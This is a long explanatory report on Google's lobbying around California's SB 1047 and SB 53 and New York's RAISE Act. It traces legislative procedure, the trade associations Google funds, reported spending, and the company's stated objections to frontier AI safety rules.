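# Google's lobbying on state frontier AI bills, from California's SB 1047 to New York's RAISE Act

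## What were SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and where could a company influence them?

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are bills meant to reduce the risk that the most powerful AI models cause a disaster. The legislatures passed them in 2024 and 2025, and two of the three are now law. All three cover these "frontier models", which they define mainly as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies work at that scale. MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks state legislation, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers that the New York bill would reach. Congress had stalled, so the states acted first, and Google had to deal with two state governments instead of one federal law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of these laws, also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted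 one.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, such as mass deaths, and to have a written safety plan before training a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* quotes his main objection, that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems whether or not they were used in a high-risk setting.

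Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill based on the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. It is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and limit severe risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

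The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came from two New York Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The version that passed in June 2025 required developers to publish a safety protocol and quickly report safety incidents, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The rewritten law is much closer to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

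| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Wiener | Wiener | Gounardes and Bores |
| First vote of a full chamber | Senate, 32–1, 21 May 2024 | Senate, 37–0, 2025 | Senate, 12 June 2025 |
| Late amendments | 15 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 3 and 9 June 2025 |
| Final passage | Assembly 48–16, 28 August 2024; Senate 30–9, 29 August 2024 | September 2025 | Both houses, 12 June 2025 |
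| Governor's decision | Veto, 29 September 2024 | Signature, late September 2025 | Signature, 19 December 2025 |
| Rewrite after signature | None | None | S. 8828, signed 27 March 2026 |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Google already did part of this voluntarily. Since May 2024, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has published a Frontier Safety Framework, which describes the model capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what protections it then applies. SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act require a company of Google's size to publish and follow a document of this kind, with fines if it fails to do either.

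### Sacramento

A California bill goes first to one or more policy committees, chosen by subject. In the Assembly, SB 1047 went to Privacy and Consumer Protection and then to Judiciary, which passed it on 2 July 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. This stage produces the most documents. Before a hearing, the committee's staff write an analysis that explains the bill, quotes supporters and opponents, and lists who is on each side. A company can send a letter, provide a witness, or negotiate with the bill's author. A group that wants to keep negotiating can register as "oppose unless amended", meaning it will drop its opposition if legislators make the changes it has asked for.

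The staff also decide what members read first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the dangers of the technology, an opening those companies' lobbyists would not have chosen. A bill's supporters can influence it even earlier, because California lets outside groups "sponsor" a bill, meaning they help draft and promote it. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

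The bill then goes to the appropriations committee, which formally weighs what it would cost the state but can also hold it back or require changes before letting it through. That makes the committee a natural place for a deal. SB 1047 came out of Assembly Appropriations on 15 August 2024 with large amendments. The Tech Policy Press tracker attributes these to "industry engagement", and Bustamante, in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, also writes that Wiener amended the bill in response to industry advice. But the companies did not all want the same thing from Wiener, since Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill while Anthropic gave it cautious support.

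The full house votes on the floor, and if the second house has changed the text, the first has to vote again. The Senate passed the original SB 1047 by 32–1 in May and the softened version by 30–9 in August. It is odd that the weaker bill drew more opponents. Lobbying over the summer would explain it, though the vote totals don't show whose lobbying it was. Business groups also track how legislators vote. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, ranks the chamber's priority bills and announces that a record of each legislator's votes on key bills will follow.

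A bill's text can also change very late. SB 53 had already cleared the Assembly privacy committee 10–0 when amendments dated 5 September 2025 brought it back for another hearing on 11 September. The staff analysis for that hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen ways the bill had narrowed since the earlier vote and gives the purpose as "to address opposition concerns". This is an unusually frank official acknowledgement that lobbying worked, though the analysis does not attribute any of the thirteen changes to a particular opponent.

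The governor acts last and must accept or reject the bill as written. For bills passed by the end of August 2024, the deadline was 30 September, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of both houses, but LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, notes that this rarely happens. An override of SB 1047 was very unlikely because the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 of 80 votes, six short of two-thirds, although its 30 of 40 votes in the Senate were enough. A company that has failed to stop a bill in the legislature therefore still has a month to persuade the governor to veto it.

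### Albany

The early stages in New York look similar. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) dates Gounardes's Senate version of the RAISE Act to 27 March 2025. Bores's Assembly version went through the committees on Codes, Ways and Means, and Rules. The sponsors amended the bill more than once along the way, and a company could lobby them as it could in Sacramento.

The floor stage took one day. On 12 June 2025, the Senate took the bill out of committee, passed it and sent it to the Assembly, which substituted it for its own version and passed it. Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) lists no further action until 9 December, when the bill went to the governor.

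Those 180 days are the largest difference between the two capitals. New York's constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill (thirty if the legislature is out of session), but that period begins only when the bill reaches the governor, and the constitution sets no deadline for sending it. MultiState explains that legislative rules set a deadline if the Assembly passes the bill first, but if the Senate does, as happened with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can ask to have it held, normally until the governor requests it. By long custom the governor requests bills in batches and can leave the contentious ones until the end of the year. Hochul had done this before with a ban on non-compete agreements, which the legislature passed in June 2023. She requested it on 22 December and vetoed it.

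This gave lobbyists an extra half-year to persuade one person, Governor Hochul, who was facing re-election. San Francisco Public Press (2026), a local news outlet that has followed both laws, cites New York Times reports that people on both sides of the bill helped her raise money while she was deciding on it. Bores, the bill's author, co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000 for her campaign. She also raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway and from Julie Samuels, president of the industry group Tech:NYC, which had lobbied against the bill.

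The waiting period matters so much because the governor can sign or veto the bill at the end of it. In New York, unlike in California, the governor can also negotiate a chapter amendment, a second bill that rewrites the one she is about to sign. She tells the sponsors and legislative leaders which changes she wants, and they settle the terms. She then signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce another with the agreed changes, which can be technical or can gut the law. No rule obliges the legislature to keep the agreement once she has signed, but according to MultiState no legislature has yet broken one. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any governor before her, on roughly one bill in seven.

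The sponsors have a weak position in these talks because they know the alternative is a veto. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with California's law or to veto it. The compromise took much of California's text and kept some of New York's. She signed the act on 19 December, and the rewrite reached the legislature in early January. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* repeals the article that Hochul had just signed into law and replaces it with a new one.

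This second bill did go through committees and public votes. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Senate passed it on 28 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. But the bargaining was already over, so an objection in committee had little chance of changing the terms. The original, stronger act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after its signature. On a plain reading, it was in force for eight days before the second bill postponed everything to 2027.

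### What lobbying leaves on the record

Lobbying in these two capitals leaves several kinds of trace, and they are not equally useful.

The best evidence is a signed letter, because the sender gives reasons and usually names the changes it wants. On SB 53, for example, CalChamber wrote jointly with the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, two trade associations (groups that member companies fund and that lobby in their own names). Among other things, they asked for at least 60 days in which a company could correct a violation, a request specific enough to compare with the final law. Counting letters is much less informative. Of the 79 letters that New York legislators received on the RAISE Act, 73 supported it, by San Francisco Public Press's count, but the governor still had it rewritten.

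Committee analyses record positions on a bill in a standard, easily searched form. The September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the supporters, five business groups in opposition and four more at "oppose unless amended". Google is in none of the three lists, which means only that it had registered no position of its own with the committee. It could have been content with the bill, indifferent to it, or willing to let an association speak for it. The staff also cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so even the listed positions may be slightly out of date.

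Testimony is firmer evidence of a company's position than a list entry, because a witness speaks in public for a named employer and has to answer questions. But testimony is brief, and a company that does not want to be seen opposing a safety bill can choose not to testify.

Lobbying disclosures are periodic filings in which companies and associations report to the state what they spent and which bills they lobbied on. They include companies that kept quiet in public, but they don't show what a company asked for. Anthropic, for example, spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to the California records that the Public Press examined. It endorsed the bill, but someone who saw only the spending could easily have taken it for opposition.

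Press statements are public and attributable, but companies write them to reveal very little. After the SB 1047 veto, Google emailed reporters to thank Newsom "for helping California continue to lead in building responsible AI tools". The email shows that Google was pleased, but not what it had asked legislators for during the summer. The other side's statements need the same care. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes announced the signing of the RAISE Act as a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". This is one side's claim about a whole industry, so it is weak evidence about any one firm.

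Companies can also influence bills in ways that leave no public record. California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts lawmakers' correspondence. When the Public Press requested documents on Wiener's contacts with industry while he was revising SB 53, he did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them, so outsiders cannot tell who requested or drafted the late changes. New York does not disclose the details of chapter-amendment talks either. Outsiders have only Hochul's signing memo, in which she asked for "certain clarifications", the final text, and what participants tell reporters. Gounardes has said that her office insisted on California's approach and that he could not change its position. That is probably true, but he sponsored the bill and was explaining why he accepted a weaker law.

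A letter or statement from Google is evidence of what Google wanted, or at least of what it was willing to say it wanted. A letter from a trade association that Google belongs to is evidence of the association's position, but Google may have pushed for that position, gone along with it, or argued against it and lost. If a bill changed in a way that companies had been asking for, but no document shows who requested the change, Google's part in it is an inference, however likely.

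## Who spoke for Google in the two state capitals, and what was spent?

By September 2025 Google had registered no position on SB 53 with the Assembly's privacy committee. But CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), all of which Google funds, had written to legislators about the bill. They are among nine Google-funded associations that lobbied on at least one of the three bills. It is harder to determine how much of their lobbying counts as Google's, and the size of the payments helps only a little.

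### The nine associations

Google's own *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* is the best evidence of its ties to politically active groups. It lists those that get the largest contributions from Google's US policy team. The 2025 edition includes CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Tech:NYC.

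That is good enough for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both passed in 2025. SB 1047 is harder, because the letters about it date from 2024. Google certainly funded CCIA that year, since it reported paying the association $7 million between July and September. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) names Google as one of the first corporate partners of Chamber of Progress, a center-left coalition of tech companies. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* still counts Google as a member in 2026, so Google was very probably paying it in 2024 too. For the other seven groups, the earliest evidence is from 2025. Companies don't usually join and leave such groups from year to year, so Google probably supported most of them during the fight over SB 1047, but that is an assumption.

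In April 2025 TechNet listed Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and chief legal officer, on its Executive Council, so Google helps run TechNet as well as paying it. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025), an investigation of Google's lobbying in California, found that Google had reported lobbying payments that year of almost $100,000 to CalChamber and $2,500 to TechNet.

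| Association | Tie to Google, 2024 or earlier | Tie to Google, 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | $7 million, July–September 2024 | On Google's 2025 list |
| Chamber of Progress | Founding partner, 2021 | On Google's 2025 list; member in 2026 |
| TechNet | – | On Google's 2025 list; Walker on Executive Council; $2,500 for lobbying |
| CalChamber | – | On Google's 2025 list; almost $100,000 for lobbying |
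| NetChoice, SIIA, CTA, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Tech:NYC | – | On Google's 2025 list |

BSA (2024), an association of business-software companies, wrote to the chair of the Assembly privacy committee on 11 June 2024 to complain that SB 1047 was "extremely prescriptive" and held developers responsible for what other companies did with their models. BSA's list of members, in a footnote, includes OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, and BSA is also missing from Google's 2025 list. The letter is therefore not evidence of what Google wanted or paid for.

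### What membership proves

Google's membership in any of the nine groups is fair evidence that it helped pay for that group's position, but not that it wrote the position or agreed with it.

Google's list is itself a good argument for being this cautious. The company gives money to the American Civil Liberties Union and the Federalist Society, and to the Center for American Progress as well as the Cato Institute. Nobody could agree with all of them. (It also funds AEI, which published *Regulating the Frontier*.)

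Google's *Transparency*, a page about its political activity, says the company respects "the independence and agency of trade associations" and that supporting a group doesn't mean endorsing its whole agenda. This position lets Google fund an argument without having to defend it, but other companies' memberships support the point. TechNet has announced Anthropic as a member and separately welcomed OpenAI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while TechNet was asking legislators to change it. TechNet's letter is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's view of the bill, and it may not reflect Google's either, even with Walker on the council.

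Chamber of Progress goes further and denies that its funders have any control. In the profile it supplied for National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, the group says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it doesn't speak for individual companies. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, told Axios that partners wouldn't sit on its board.

This rules out formal control, but there are other ways to have influence. In emails leaked to Politico in 2021, a Google employee asked colleagues to help the Chamber fill a job and mentioned "regular communication" with it. Kovacevich used to lead Google's policy and external affairs team, so he hardly needs a vote of the members to know what Google thinks of a bill. That doesn't mean he acts on it, and the Chamber has other funders to satisfy.

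CCIA is the one case where the money is large enough to call the rule into question. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom that analyzes the state's lobbying data, found that CCIA reported spending nearly $7.4 million in California in 2024, of which $7 million came from Google. Google supplied about 95% of the money, so the advertising campaign it funded was effectively Google's. But that campaign was about a different subject, and writing a letter about an AI bill costs very little, so the payment is almost no evidence of who decided what CCIA's letters on AI would say.

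### Google's spending in Sacramento

Google spent $6.2 million lobbying California's government from 2005 through 2023, according to LAist. That was little for a company of its size, and Google then spent far more than that total in a single summer.

| Period | Google's reported California lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2005–2023, total | $6.2 million |
| July–September 2023 | $120,000 |
| January–June 2024 | about $520,000 |
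| July–September 2024 | $10.7 million |
| 2025, as disclosed by mid-September | nearly $700,000 |
| 2025, full year | more than $3.5 million |

The $10.7 million was not simply the amount Google spent to defeat SB 1047, although that quarter was decisive for the bill. The filing for the quarter shows why.

CalMatters (2024) found that Google had sent most of the money, $9.75 million, to two organizations: $7 million to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both groups spent almost their entire budgets for the quarter on Washington, D.C., advertising firms, running television and social media ads against two bills that would have made Google and other large platforms pay for news. State Senator Steve Glazer, who wrote one of the bills, estimated that it would raise about $500 million a year. In August, Google avoided both bills by agreeing to put $55 million over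 five years into a fund for local newsrooms, along with money for AI.

The remaining amount after those two payments, about $950,000, had to cover everything else Google did in Sacramento that quarter, including any work on SB 1047. In the filing, Google reported lobbying the governor's office and several state agencies, and lobbying on more than 30 bills. It didn't break down the spending, which California doesn't require. According to CalMatters, the state also doesn't require companies to disclose which officials their lobbyists met or which lobbyist worked on which bill.

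So $950,000 is a rough ceiling on what Google reported spending on SB 1047 in the decisive quarter, and the real figure is probably well below it. The news bills don't explain the whole increase, because $950,000 is still nearly eight times the $120,000 that Google spent on all its California lobbying in the same months of 2023, according to CalMatters. SB 1047 is one likely reason for the rest.

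Wiener's account fits a modest figure. He told CalMatters that Google was a leading voice against his bill but seemed to direct its efforts outside the Capitol. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he said. His account carries some weight because he had every reason to blame his defeat on Big Tech money and didn't. However, he could only see the lobbying that reached the legislature. Google also reported lobbying the governor's office that quarter, and the governor vetoed the bill.

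Adding the associations' totals to Google's also counts some of the money twice. Google reports the $7 million because it bought CCIA's services, and CCIA reports the same money when it spends it. CalMatters acknowledges that its statewide total of $540 million for 2024 includes duplicates of this kind.

CalMatters found in campaign finance records that Google wrote checks totaling $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. The legislature had already voted, and Newsom was not among the recipients, so the checks are better understood as a way to build general goodwill than as an attempt to influence his decision on the bill.

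Google's spending fell in 2025, though it stayed far above its old level. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) puts the year's lobbying at more than $3.5 million and describes the subjects as "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence". The Markup had counted about $700,000 by mid-September. Companies file quarterly, so the lower figure probably covers January to June. That would leave about $2.8 million for the second half of the year, when the legislature finished SB 53 and Newsom signed it. The timing would fit a late push on SB 53 or on many other bills equally well, since California's legislature does much of its work in the last weeks of the session.

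Google rarely says in public what it wants from its lobbying. When The Markup counted in 2025, Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and had stated a public position on only one, about online age verification. It had no public position on AB 566, a privacy bill requiring browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to share personal data. But Google emailed small-business owners, including one in Rhode Island, asking them to sign a petition against the bill from the Connected Commerce Council, which Google funds. Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, learned about the emails from a reporter. Google had reported no payments to the council for lobbying in California, so someone reading only the filings would have missed this part of the campaign.

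Nothing in The Markup's account suggests that Google did the same with SB 53, on which it had no registered position either.

Google's lobbyists also work on the text of bills, sometimes before a legislator has introduced them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said Google worked with a nonprofit on a Colorado chatbot bill, and an anonymous Republican lawmaker who said a Google lobbyist had asked them to sponsor it.

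### Google's spending in Albany

Less information is available for New York. Google posts its federal lobbying reports on its website but refers readers to each state's database for state filings. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) draws on a late 2025 review of records from the state's ethics and lobbying commission. It finds that a handful of large tech companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023.

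Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), a shorter article from the same day, reports more specifically that Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta had "concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act". This is the best evidence that Google treated the act as a priority, because the article names Alphabet and probably draws on the companies' own filings.

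The figure doesn't show the cost of lobbying on the RAISE Act itself, because "bills like" it could include any number of other AI bills. It also doesn't show what Alphabet asked for.

For comparison, City & State (2026), a magazine about New York politics, ranks Homeowners for Financial Empowerment, a group backed by Airbnb, eighth among the state's biggest lobbying spenders. The group paid a single firm $2.3 million for advertising, printing and consulting. Alphabet's largest lobbying effort is in Washington. It spent $4.13 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than the roughly $3.5 million that Google reported in California for all of 2025.

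### The campaigns that other people ran

Other companies and investors ran the loudest campaigns against the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), ran the largest. San Francisco Public Press reports that it had more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. Ron Conway, the investor who helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco, was also a main backer. Bores, the act's Assembly author, became the committee's first named target when he ran for Congress, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the large tech companies.

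Neither the Public Press nor the Tech Oversight Project names Google as a donor. The Tech Oversight Project's omission is stronger evidence that Google did not donate, because the group would have wanted to name it.

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, worked directly on the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting supporters and organizing petitions and social media posts. The network had also spent more than $100,000 since June on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of this went to Google ads about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times. The only documented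 money involving Google in this campaign was what it received for selling advertising space.

The Verge reported in December 2025 that the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions started by IBM and Meta, had also advertised against the act. Neither the Alliance nor the American Innovators Network is on Google's 2025 list. The list covers only the largest recipients, so Google's policy team could have made a small contribution to either group, but it was not a major funder of either.

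The act's two authors also described pressure from investors. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that during the talks over the rewrite "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community", and he named Andreessen Horowitz. Bores complained to Transformer about California venture capital groups that had declined to comment on his drafts and then spent money to kill the bill. He contrasted them with unnamed groups that had engaged with the text.

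Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and Tech:NYC all lobbied against the RAISE Act. Google helps to fund all three, so by the rule above it still helped to pay for their opposition. There is no evidence that Google helped to fund the super PAC or the advertisements against the bill.

In California, Google and Meta each gave $5 million to a political committee called California Leads, according to CalMatters' analysis of 2025 spending. The committee's only other donor was SV Angel, Conway's venture capital firm. Google therefore gave to the same committee as a backer of Leading the Future, but that does not amount to funding Leading the Future itself.

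The donation is also compatible, though barely, with what Google tells the public. Google writes in *Transparency* that it has chosen not to make "independent expenditures" for or against candidates, meaning advertising and similar spending that it would do itself. The same page allows for direct contributions to state candidates and committees, and a committee can then spend the money on elections in its own name.

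Google also made a much smaller payment with a more direct link to SB 53. In June 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, it gave $10,000 to a nonprofit at Wiener's request. California calls this a "behested payment" and requires its disclosure. Meta made 34 such payments in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of various officials. By comparison, Google's $10,000 looks like a routine courtesy, and connecting it with the late changes to the bill would be a stretch.

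California Leads still had more than $9.5 million at the end of 2025, three months after Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't have spent much on that fight. Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that such money has an effect before anyone spends it, because legislators "see that war chest" and worry about their next election. That is plausible, but the effect would be very hard to trace in the text of a particular bill.

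## Why did Google oppose SB 1047?

Google told California officials in June 2024 that SB 1047 would hold back innovation without doing much about the known risks of AI. It also claimed that the bill would make California one of the worst places in the world to develop and release AI. Little else is public about Google's own reasons. The more detailed objections, about liability, open models and the need for federal rules, came from trade associations, including several that Google helps fund.

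Wiener changed the bill several times, and some objections fit one version better than another. Google's letter is best compared with the June 2024 text.

### The bill in June 2024

The Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 1047 on 18 June and rewrote much of it. The table summarizes the new text from the committee's analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

| Subject | Text of June 2024 |
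|---|---|
| Models covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or made by fine-tuning (further training) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Critical harm | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing serious crimes on its own; other harms of similar gravity |
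| Before training | Protection against theft and misuse; the ability to carry out a full shutdown; a written safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model will not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Before release | A risk assessment and safeguards; from 1 January 2028, a certificate from an accredited outside auditor; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains |
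| After release | Yearly certification of compliance, under penalty of perjury; a report on each safety incident within 72 hours |
| Computing clusters | Operators must identify customers who use enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the training down |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation; up to 30% for later ones |

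The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power in the bill's definition. Wiener was therefore proposing to regulate the next generation of models before anyone knew what they could do.

Much of the argument was about the phrase "reasonable assurance". The bill defined it as less than full or practical certainty, but developers would have had to provide it before training, when there was no model to test. In practice, a developer would have had to write down its planned tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and then follow that plan. The reporting duty was also broad, because a safety incident didn't have to hurt anyone. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make it work) would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

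For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum penalty would have been roughly $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, which Google could easily have paid. But the attorney general could also have asked a court to have a model shut down or deleted, and losing a flagship model would have cost Google far more.

The bill would have applied to Google both as a developer of frontier models and as a provider of computing power through Google Cloud. As a cloud provider, Google would have had to check on some of its largest customers, a few of which compete with it in AI. Developers and cluster operators would also have had to publish uniform price schedules. Google had an obvious commercial interest in both duties, but neither of the press accounts of its letter mentions them.

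An early industry objection had made the bill stricter. The previous text let a developer exempt a model by determining, before training, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a "catch-22" because a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. The committee's staff agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it, so every covered model had to meet the full set of duties.

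Wiener's amendments of 15 August mostly loosened the bill. They removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office that would have reviewed companies' certifications and accredited auditors, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". But it also required yearly outside audits from 2026, two years earlier than the June text.

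A contemporary press report, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, describes the changes as concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic is easier to connect with a particular change, because it had asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division and he had said publicly that he was open to the idea. Google's known objections were too general for an amendment to satisfy.

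### What Google told legislators

*Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024), an edition of Politico's California Playbook newsletter, reported on 26 June that Google had for months mostly let trade groups such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress speak about SB 1047. That approach wasn't working, since the bill had passed the Senate almost unanimously and was meeting little resistance in the Assembly. In June, Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to assemblymembers and the Newsom administration.

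Google wrote to Governor Newsom's staff three months before he decided on the bill. Korte and Gardiner noted that warnings about damage to the industry did not seem to be persuading legislators but might have more effect on Newsom, who had said in May that over-regulation could put California "in a perilous position". Google may well have expected to lose in the legislature and started lobbying the governor early, though copying in his staff could also have been ordinary practice.

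The full text of Friend's letter doesn't seem to be public, so this account relies on press reports. Korte and Gardiner paraphrase her as saying that the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks and harms. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a CalMatters report from August 2024, quotes Google's claim that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The report doesn't date the letter it quotes, which is probably Friend's but could be a second one.

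The same report describes the letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft as lengthy, so Google probably made other arguments that neither account includes. It also notes that the companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, and that Google declined to comment on them. The subject was awkward for Google because current and former employees of Google and OpenAI had publicly asked for better whistleblower protections earlier that summer.

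Google had not registered opposition by the June hearing. The committee listed 19 organizations in opposition, including seven of the nine Google-funded associations described in the previous section (NetChoice and Tech:NYC were not listed). According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), six of those seven also sent someone to the hearing, but nobody spoke for Google. The main witnesses against the bill were Ronak Daylami of CalChamber and a representative of a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego, who conceded that the bill would not cover the company's own model.

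This describes Google's formal position only in mid-June. The company may have registered its opposition later, before the Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July or the floor votes in August. No known letter from Google asks Newsom for a veto, although Google reported lobbying his office in that quarter. Google did some of its lobbying out of public view that year. The Markup found that Google had used its emails to small businesses in 2024 too, to oppose an earlier privacy bill that Newsom vetoed.

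### Known risks, innovation and California's standing

Google was right that the bill did little about known harms. Ari Kagan, who testified for one of the sponsors, said it dealt with risks "that current models do not pose but the next generation may". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a group of associations, made the same complaint more bluntly, calling the harms "theoretical".

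But Google was taking these risks seriously. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published a month before Friend wrote, commits the company to test for severe dangers that its models might pose in future. If a danger is plausible enough for Google to test for, it is hard to see why the state should require the tests only after the danger has happened. The definition of critical harm was not controversial in June either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, said at the hearing that nobody had complained to her directly about it.

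Google could have meant that legislators should deal with present harms first, which would be reasonable, but its other lobbying that year makes this less convincing. Bauer-Kahan had her own bill to address a present harm, discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* names Google among the companies that lobbied against it. Google may have had good objections to that bill's text, but it was opposing SB 1047, a bill about future risks, for neglecting known risks while also opposing a bill that addressed them.

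The claim about innovation depends on what compliance would have cost. At the June hearing, legislators asked about this cost when they questioned Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and takes no position on legislation. He estimated that the testing would take weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, which is a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a $100 million model. Google's extra cost would have been lower because it had already promised to do such tests.

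Painter estimated only the cost of testing 2024 models. He did not include auditors, lawyers or the delay if a test found something dangerous, and even a few weeks matter to companies racing to release new models. The tests alone would probably not have slowed Google much, but the legal consequences of getting them wrong might have. The associations made a stronger case about those consequences than anything reported from Google's letter.

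Google's warning about California covered both development and deployment, which the bill would have affected differently. Moving researchers to another state would not have exempted a company, because the duties applied to anyone doing business in California. When Daylami raised the risk of companies moving to a neighboring state, Wiener called it "a little bit of a red herring". Encina Advisors (2024), in an economic analysis on CalChamber's website, also suggested that moving to another state could be attractive, partly because it would cost less than moving overseas. But to escape the bill, a company would also have had to give up its Californian customers.

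The claim about deployment is more plausible. A company can keep a model out of a market whose rules it dislikes, and Meta had just done so in Europe with its advanced multimodal models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, cited that example in an August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Google could have withheld its models from California, but that would have been a drastic step in its home state.

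The prediction that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" is still hard to defend. The European Union's AI Act sets a comparable threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so more models fall under it. The associations that jointly asked for a veto argued that some of SB 1047's mandates went further than the EU's, which may be true of individual provisions. Nobody can check the prediction because the bill never took effect. Wiener answered that companies had threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy law and then stayed.

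### The associations' case

CalChamber's coalition wrote against the bill at almost every stage. Its arguments are much better documented than Google's, but they are the coalition's own.

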